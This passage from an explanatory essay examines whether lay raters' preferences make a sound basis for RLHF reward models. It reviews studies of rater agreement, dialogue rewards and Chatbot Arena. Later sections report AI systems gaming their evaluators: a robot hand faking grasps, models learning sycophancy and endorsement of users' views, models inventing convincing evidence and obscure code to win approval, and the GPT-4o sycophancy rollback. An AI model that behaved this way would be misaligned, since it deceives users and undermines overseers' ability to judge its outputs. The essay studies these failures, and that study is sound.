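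These results support pooling more than comparison, because raters gave scores in the emotion task and either scores or categories in the others. Snow and colleagues also picked tasks they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn, so the results may not hold for subjects such as drug interactions.

Snow and colleagues also used a little expert knowledge to improve the votes. They checked each worker against some items that experts had labelled, then weighted the worker's vote by reliability. In the simplest version, the weight is ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the worker's accuracy. A worker who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets 0. A worker who is right 40 per cent of the time gets −0.41, so the vote counts towards the opposite answer. A fuller version raised accuracy by about 4 percentage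 points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the order of events. Expert labels aren't essential. As Snow and colleagues note, Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the raters' biases and the right answers together. It relies on how the raters' answers agree and differ, so a mistake that most of them share can pass for the right answer.

### What the specialists still do

If a developer chooses pairs at random, many of the answers will do little to improve the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data and generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. They then showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. This helped on some tasks and made results worse on others.

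The method was crude because disagreement is only a rough guide to how informative an answer will be. Suppose several candidate reward models all give a 50 per cent chance that the rater will prefer the first of two clips. The rater's answer is unpredictable, but it gives no information about which model is right. If half of the models instead put the chance at 95 per cent and the other half put it at 5 per cent, the answer will be strong evidence against one half, and will give about 0.71 bits of information out of a possible 1.

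Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose pairs by this calculation. It requires many plausible reward models, which takes a lot of computation when each is a neural network. To reduce the computation, they vary only a few combinations of the network's settings and update the range of plausible values after each answer. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four established alternatives and ran much faster. Researchers were still working on how to choose good pairs nine years after the backflip, which suggests that the task should not be left to lay raters.

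Designing the reward model also takes expertise. Researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind had to decide how long the clips should be, how many frames the network should see at once, how to stop it memorising the labels, and how often to assume that raters answer at random. A designer also has to notice when training goes wrong, as it did on Pong. These choices can affect the results as much as the raters do. Yuan and colleagues warn that the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can both considerably change final performance.

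Specialists come closest to writing a reward by hand when they write the raters' instructions. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to stay near a target, the contractors' guide ranked an arm that is close for a while and then far away below one that stays at a middling distance throughout. This rule determines how performance at different moments should add up, which most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' gridworld got wrong. Chatbot developers write much longer guides. In 2022, OpenAI gave its raters pages of advice on ranking helpful, truthful and harmless replies, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes as the specification that really shapes the labels.

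Much of this work carries over from one goal to the next. Christiano and colleagues kept the same settings when they moved on to new behaviours, so they didn't have to redesign the reward model for a backflip. The instructions have to change with the goal, but changing them can be quick. Contractors' instructions for Enduro were to reward passing as many cars as possible, while those for a version of the same game were to prefer clips in which the car neither passed anyone nor fell behind.

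## Why conversation quality was given to lay raters

Raters needed only one or two sentences of instruction for Enduro because the researchers could say what they wanted the driver to do. Nobody can describe a good conversation that briefly, but any fluent speaker has had plenty of practice at conversation, and Kahneman and Klein say that sound intuition depends on such practice. This is the simplest argument for premise 5, that lay raters' verdicts track the intended goal or miss it only at random.

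A second argument is that the listener's reaction is part of what makes a conversation good. If a condolence message strikes a widow as cold, it has partly failed, even if a linguist would call it warm. A Breakout score, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is watching. An ordinary user's verdict on a reply is therefore evidence of its quality and, for some aspects of quality, partly determines it. This strengthens one reason for preferring lay raters to domain experts, since ordinary users are the people the system is meant to please. A banker reading an explanation of mortgages may fill in a missing step without noticing, while a first-time buyer gets stuck on it.

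### What a listener can settle

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter telling their landlord that they are moving out. The letter is polite and easy to follow, but it gives 30 days' notice when the lease requires 60.

| Aspect of the letter | Can a lay rater judge it by reading? | What else the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Yes | To know about as much as the user |
| Tone and tact | Yes | To share the user's idea of politeness |
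| Relevance | Mostly | To know what the user meant to ask for |
| Truth | No | The contract, or knowledge of tenancy law |
| Safety | No | To know what will happen once the user sends it |
| Long-term benefit | No | To know how the move turns out |

Even when judging clarity, tone and relevance, the rater has to resemble the user. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers. Their contractors had to infer each customer's intention from the request alone, and the researchers warned that the contractors could guess wrong.

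The researchers also found limits to lay judgement on safety. They first asked contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the reply. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content.

Lay raters can judge whether a reply is true when the request includes all the necessary information, as in summarising a document, because they can check the reply against it. In tasks of this kind, InstructGPT's replies contained invented information about half as often as those of GPT-3, the model it started from (21 per cent against 41). Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the requests, and question answering and classification only about 18 per cent, so readers could judge much of the work.

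### Three formulas for good conversation

Before RLHF, researchers tried to write rewards for conversation by hand. This is easy when the conversation has a task. *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) explains that researchers could usually reward a system for completing the task, but for open-ended chat they had to write formulas for the qualities they wanted.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started from a chatbot trained on film subtitles. When two copies talked to each other, they often got stuck repeating "See you later" or "I don't know what you are talking about". The researchers therefore rewarded each turn with a weighted sum:

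r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

- r₁ measures how easy the turn is to answer. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The less likely a language model is to answer the turn with one of them, the higher r₁ is.
- r₂ measures new information. It is −ln(c), where c is the similarity between this turn and the same speaker's previous one, up to a maximum of 1.
- r₃ measures coherence. It is high when a language model gives the turn a high probability after the previous two turns, and could also work backwards from it to the other speaker's last turn.

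Suppose a speaker has been talking about football. Another remark about football might have a similarity of 0.9 to the last one, which gives r₂ = 0.11. A sudden remark about tax might have a similarity of 0.1, which gives r₂ = 2.30. Since r₂ has a weight of 0.25, changing the subject adds 0.25 × (2.30 − 0.11) = 0.55 points. This raises the total reward unless coherence, which has a weight of 0.5, falls by more than 1.1. Li and colleagues found that the chatbot sometimes drifted to less relevant topics.

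The formula still helped a good deal. When crowdsourced judges compared five-turn conversations, they preferred the new chatbot's 72 per cent of the time and the old one's 12 per cent; the rest were ties. For single replies, the split was only 40 per cent to 36. The new chatbot had learned to end its turns with questions. For example, it answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

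It also got stuck in a new way. In one simulated conversation, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age, and each time answered "Daniel" and "Twelve". The formula did not detect this loop because it compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker, and those were always different. Anyone reading the conversation would notice the loop the second time round. Li and colleagues concluded that no handwritten reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

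### Scoring replies by word overlap

Researchers also needed a cheap way to measure whether their chatbots were improving. Many borrowed formulas from machine translation and summarisation, such as BLEU and METEOR, which scored a chatbot's reply by how many words or phrases it shared with a person's actual reply. This works better for translation, where good answers tend to resemble one another. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a film. The friend said no and proposed something active, while the chatbot agreed and mentioned a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words, so the chatbot scores zero.

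Liu and colleagues compared the formulas' scores with those of 25 volunteers, who rated replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the conversation. Half of the conversations came from Twitter and half from a technical help forum for the operating system Ubuntu. On Twitter, the best formula had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the volunteers' scores. On Ubuntu, no formula's correlation clearly differed from zero. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95 on both sets of conversations.

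The last figure overstates the volunteers' reliability. Each group had about a dozen people, so averaging removed much of the random error. One reply in five was a random line from another conversation, which is easy to rate low. The volunteers also came from a computer science department, so they probably weren't lay raters when they judged answers about Ubuntu. But these advantages don't explain why the formulas failed to match the volunteers' ratings, because the formulas were compared with the same averages on the same replies.

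### Comparing whole conversations

Once people replaced formulas as the judges, researchers still had to decide what to ask them. Raters who compare two single replies can't tell whether a chatbot repeats itself over a conversation, and raters who score whole conversations run into the problems with scales again. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) proposed comparing two whole conversations. A crowdworker sees them side by side, with one speaker highlighted in each, and chooses between the highlighted speakers.

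The researchers tried 13 questions and kept those on which crowdworkers agreed most. When asked which speaker was more interesting to talk to, 81.5 per cent gave the same answer, compared with only 69.6 per cent when asked which was more boring. Agreement reached 87.5 per cent for "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The researchers tested each question with about 20 people on a single pair of conversations, so these gaps amount to only a few answers.

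The researchers also checked each crowdworker by first having them compare a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, and discarded the answers of anyone who didn't prefer the human speaker. With these precautions, comparison picked out slightly more differences than scoring did. On one set of speakers, comparison gave statistically clear results for 8 of 10 pairs, while scoring did so for 6. The comparisons also ranked seven chatbots and a group of human speakers without any cycles. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Facebook's BlenderBot, adopted the method as its main test and kept the same wording.

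When crowdworkers compared a chatbot that could consult Wikipedia with a similar one that couldn't, they picked the first as more knowledgeable only 49 per cent of the time. They may have been right to see little difference, because both chatbots chose their replies from a stock of existing ones, which could contain facts. But nobody in the experiment checked the facts, so it measured which chatbot sounded more knowledgeable. Li, Weston and Roller warn that high agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that they interpret a question as intended.

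In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) then compared five ways of collecting crowdworkers' judgements. In each of three tests, they compared a version of BlenderBot with another chatbot that differed from it in one respect. The table shows how often BlenderBot won on the question of which speaker people preferred. For methods in which crowdworkers rated one chatbot at a time, the researchers calculated how often BlenderBot's rating would beat the other chatbot's.

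| Method | Rival writes shorter replies | Rival is a smaller model | Rival had no training on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two conversations each chatbot had with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply on its own | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score one whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

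No method worked best in every case. Choosing a reply at every turn worked best when the other model hadn't been trained on conversations, probably because a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a chat. When the other model was smaller, scoring one conversation worked as well as comparing two, which is evidence against a strong reading of premise 3. However, scores varied more between batches of raters than comparisons did.

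The results for reply length are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be better and considered a method more sensitive if BlenderBot won by more. By that standard, comparing conversations (77 per cent for BlenderBot) was more sensitive than scoring them (58 per cent). But the chatbots differed only in the length of their replies, and the researchers suspect that seeing them side by side makes this difference more obvious. Users talk to one chatbot at a time, so the smaller preference may better reflect their experience.

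Smith and colleagues also note that trained experts and crowdworkers can favour the same chatbot, although experts agree with one another more and so need fewer judgements to reach a clear result. Neither group is necessarily the chatbot's intended audience. People who talk to it for their own reasons are closer to that audience, but experiments with them are hard to set up and repeat.

### Choosing and coaching the raters

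OpenAI had already found that hiring raters and asking for their preferences wasn't enough. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four outputs, and when the task was summarising Reddit posts, they agreed with the researchers 38 per cent of the time and with one another 46 per cent. An earlier version asked for scores from 1 to 10, but raters' standards drifted as the model changed.

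Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to bring raters' judgements closer to their own by coaching them. They hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

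The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The researchers gave no fixed rules for trading one quality off against another and told raters they would learn this "through practice and feedback". This fits premise 2, because the researchers could name the qualities but not write down how to combine them. It also means that raters learned the researchers' trade-offs. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgement, and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The argument that the listener's verdict helps determine quality doesn't apply to raters who are standing in for someone else.

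These raters were also unusually well educated. About 85 per cent of the 21 who answered a survey had a university degree. Although they were not experts in machine learning, they were not representative of the public, and by the end they were trained raters.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers also labelled some data themselves and measured how far candidates agreed with them. As in the summarisation project, contractors had detailed instructions and a shared chat room. They ranked four to nine replies at a time, which was efficient because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons.

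Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. They also hired a second group who hadn't taken the screening test or produced any training data, and this group agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for consistency, although one group may have judged harder pairs than the other.

The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The researchers also divided the contractors into five sets and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the choices of the fifth set 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for contractors in the training sets. This supports the idea that raters share a standard, which premise 5 depends on. However, both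 groups came from the same suppliers, and raters can share a standard that is wrong.

Bai and colleagues came closest to using the judgement of ordinary users. They chose crowdworkers who had varied and sophisticated conversations with the chatbot, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well, without first checking whether the crowdworkers' choices matched anyone else's. But they did tell the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only replies that were both honest and helpful. When the researchers later compared some of the crowdworkers' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63 per cent of the time.

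### What an agreement rate means

These percentages are hard to compare because guessing alone produces some agreement. Two people who choose at random between two outputs agree half the time, and with four outputs they agree a quarter of the time. A common correction is to calculate how much of the possible improvement over guessing the raters achieved:

κ = (agreement − agreement by guessing) / (1 − agreement by guessing)

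This statistic, called kappa, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Agreement between raters and researchers | Observed | By guessing | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (summaries) | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Bai and colleagues | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

The coached raters' agreement was roughly twice as far above chance as that of the crowdworkers who relied on their own sense of helpfulness. Coaching may not explain all of the difference. Raters can check a summary against its source, but a chatbot's reply to an open question often has no source. The difficulty of the pairs also matters. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85 per cent for the best raters on the easiest.

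Even perfect agreement doesn't establish that the raters are right. If every pair has a better output and two raters each pick it with probability a, independently of each other, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two raters agree 73 per cent of the time, each could be right 84 per cent of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Each could equally well be right only 16 per cent of the time, since raters also agree when they make the same mistake, as the consistent novices in Jones and Alcock's calculus study illustrate. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) therefore lists agreement among raters and agreement with experts as separate checks.

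Low agreement is also ambiguous, because two raters may disagree when one has overlooked something or when they want different things. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on 65 to 80 per cent of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 per cent after discussing them. Much of their disagreement evidently came from things that discussion could clear up, though some researchers may simply have given way. Taking the majority verdict of three raters also raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the project usually collected only one verdict per pair.

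Raters also disagree because a single verdict combines several questions, and two people who see the same strengths and dangers in a reply can weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time about which reply was more helpful and 67 per cent about which was safer, but only 62 per cent when they had to give one overall verdict.

### Votes from the public

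Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, does not screen or coach its voters. A visitor writes a request, sees replies from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Because voters judge replies to their own requests, they don't risk misreading someone else's intention. For tone, clarity and relevance, their votes are probably as close as any large collection of comparisons gets to the judgment of the person the reply was written for.

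*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared some of these votes with the choices of two experts. Visitors and experts agreed between 72 and 83 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time on one set of comparisons and 90 per cent on the other. The experts disagreed mostly because the request had no single right answer. The researchers attributed the larger gap between visitors and experts mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

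The figures may overstate how well visitors distinguished between individual replies, because both sets of comparisons matched GPT-4-Turbo with a much weaker model. If visitors and experts had each chosen GPT-4-Turbo 80 per cent of the time, but based their choices on entirely different features, they would have agreed on 68 per cent of pairs by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement of 72 per cent would then be only slightly better than chance. This literature also sometimes uses "expert" loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used 58 "expert-level" raters for a related test, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than the average crowdworker.

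The comparison with experts is also from early 2024, and both the models and the voters have changed since. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to argue that people's standards have risen. Many models on the site are fixed versions that visitors judge for months, so if people come to think less of one, it isn't because the model changed. If the quality of a conversation depends partly on the listener's judgment, the same reply can become worse over time, and a reward model fitted to votes from 2023 will keep rewarding what people liked that year.

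## Errors that lay raters share and training amplifies

A developer can keep up with changing tastes by collecting new votes, but new votes don't help if most raters overlook the same fault. Premise 5 assumes that lay raters' errors are random, so it fails when most of them make the same mistake. Such a mistake does more harm in training than in a survey, because the policy learns to produce whatever the raters wrongly reward.

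### Comfort and agreement

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their sister missed their birthday dinner because she has never cared about them. The chatbot could reply that this must have hurt, or that the sister is obviously selfish. Both replies offer comfort, but the second also accepts an explanation that may be wrong, since the sister might have been ill.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call the second kind of behaviour "endorsement". They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models checked the replies for nine behaviours, three of which count as endorsement: agreeing with the user's explanation of events, agreeing with the user's moral judgement of other people, and intensifying the emotion.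 GPT-5.6 agreed with the user's explanation 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist, and with the user's moral judgement 7 points more often. In both roles it was more comforting than it was with no special instructions.

The researchers then tested whether people notice the difference. They recruited 94 American adults online, and each read one post with its three replies, filled in a lay version of the same checklist, and scored each reply for helpfulness. About three people judged each of the 90 replies. Two clinically trained raters independently assessed 60 of them. The table compares the lay raters' majority verdict with the clinically trained raters' verdict in the cases where those two agreed.

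| Kind of behaviour | Present, and lay raters noticed it | Absent, and lay raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another way to see the situation | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 86% |

The 60 per cent for endorsement means 18 of 30 instances of the behaviour. A single reply can count as several instances because it can contain all three kinds of endorsement. Lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They could tell the roles apart to some extent, guessing correctly 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

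With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. Even the two clinically trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting). The participants scored replies to strangers' problems instead of choosing between replies to their own. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they point out that it can be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly.

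It is also unclear how much of this error the lay raters shared. They hardly agreed about endorsement, with a reliability of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If raters judge each reply independently and each notices endorsement 57 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three raters would detect it about 60 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 75 per cent. Some of the missed cases may therefore be random error that a larger panel would reduce.

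The helpfulness scores are a bigger problem for premise 5. If raters rate endorsing replies as helpful as the others, a reward model fitted to their scores won't learn to penalise endorsement. But equal scores wouldn't push a policy towards endorsement either, because that would require raters to prefer the faulty reply.

### Confident mistakes

Raters seem to prefer a confident tone, and it makes them less likely to notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked several language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the results, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rates.

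The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Adding more crowdworkers would not fix this bias, because the tone of the text influences them all in the same direction.

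A separate group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. These scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a third group found the text. That doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, since good texts may also sound more assertive. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did. Refusals are easier to notice than factual errors, which take work to check.

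The standard of comparison is weak because the "experts" were the researchers, who had a hypothesis about tone and acknowledge that their marks weren't strictly unbiased. Their evidence about training is weaker still. Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

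In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading machine translation systems from an annual competition. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. A machine translation can read smoothly and still drop the word "not", which only someone who checks it against the original will notice. But the professionals also used a different rating method, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

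### How training magnifies a small bias

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an early example of a policy that learned to exploit its raters. The gripper presumably first passed between the camera and the object by chance, making the clip look like a successful grasp. A rater who preferred that clip would have trained the reward model to score the pose higher, and the policy would then have produced it more often.

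OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the image, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth. The evaluators and the way they gave feedback stayed the same. But this fix depended on the researchers noticing the trick, and on the trick being one that a visual cue could expose.

A bias can be much harder to spot in individual comparisons and still have a large effect on a trained system. Suppose a chatbot's replies vary in quality and in flattery. The two are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raters care mostly about quality, but they also like flattery a little:

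rater's score = quality + 0.2 × flattery

When raters compare two random replies, they choose the more flattering one 56 per cent of the time. A developer could easily overlook such a small preference, but best-of-N sampling can amplify it. This simple alternative to reinforcement learning generates many replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Replies to choose from | Chance that the chosen reply is more flattering than average |
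|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

The chosen replies also get much better, because quality counts five times as much as flattery. The bias does the most damage when quality can't improve further. If all 1,000 replies are equally good, the most flattering one always wins.

### Agreement with the user

The 0.2 in that formula is invented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated the effect of agreement from real choices. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. They then fitted a formula for the chance that a crowdworker would prefer the first reply:

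P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if the first reply has more of a feature, such as truthfulness, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much that feature matters to crowdworkers. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap split into named features. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

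Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though not always the best. Each feature had a modest effect, at most about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies. The crowdworkers in this project were also the users, so a reply that matched the user's views matched the rater's own.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages from users who believed them. Crowdworkers compared a reply that agreed convincingly with one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers hadn't expressed the misconceptions themselves, so agreement didn't flatter them, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

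The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For 95 per cent of the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts, so these replies were much more persuasive than a typical chatbot answer.

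They also tested how much a better judge would help. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the reply with the highest score. When Claude 2's reward model scored the replies, the chosen reply was sycophantic for about 75 per cent of the misconceptions. With an ideal judge that always scored truthful replies above sycophantic ones, this fell to about 25 per cent. The remaining cases were presumably ones where none of the 4,096 replies was truthful.

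Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects in more ordinary conditions. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies made the system less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the system became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude only that human preferences are likely part of the cause.

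Newer evidence also suggests that sycophancy has several causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so. This further training includes imitating example replies as well as learning from preferences, so raters' choices may add to a habit the models had already learned from the examples.

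### Raters who became worse at spotting wrong answers

A model can exploit a rater by agreeing with the user, but also by becoming better at defending a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this second effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

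The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

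| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 43% | 59% | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 41% | 48% | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31% | 46% | 30% | 48% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after training, but evaluators approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, so pooling more of their verdicts would probably not have helped.

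The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with it because of economic statistics it had made up. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set and often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

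When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. The difference must therefore come from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the problems were hard, so becoming more convincing may have been easier than becoming more accurate. A stronger model with more room to improve might gain more approval by being right.

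This study is better evidence against relying on unaided judgement than against lay raters in particular. Most of the people who judged the reading questions were teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten who judged programs were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, so they knew the subject. All of them judged one output at a time, so the study doesn't show how well they would have compared two side by side. The researchers also fixed the reward before training began and collected no new human judgements during it.

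### An update that users liked

OpenAI ran into the same problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

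The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

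Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy.

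OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were experts in how the model was supposed to behave. They had spent a lot of time with earlier versions and knew the company's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. A user who receives one warm reply has little reason to suspect that the model is now warm to everybody about everything.

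OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within a week of the withdrawal and calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up reward and left the other changes in place, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from users' ratings. A thumbs-up also differs from a paid rater's comparison because the user sees only one reply, chooses whether to rate it, and has no instructions. The case is still important because the same kind of approval that helped train the model also made it look ready for release.

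After the release, ChatGPT's users evidently helped to reveal a problem that had not shown up in their ratings during the small test. OpenAI watched early reactions for two days, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### What flattering replies do to people

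If a listener's reaction is part of what makes a conversation good, users who enjoy agreement may be getting what they want, and it may be wrong to call any of this an error. To answer that objection, researchers have to measure both how people rate agreeable replies and how those replies affect them. At the end of 2025, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues still complained in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy did not evaluate how people perceive it.

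*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that took their side, and half to one that disapproved of what they had done.

People whose chatbot took their side rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. They also felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Supportive replies had larger effects there, leaving people feeling 43 to 62 per cent more in the right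 and 21 to 28 per cent less willing to make amends. Participants' letters to the other person included an apology or admission of fault in 75 per cent of cases after a disapproving reply and 50 per cent after a supportive one.

Participants didn't seem to recognise that the chatbot was biased in their favour. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that people described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence.

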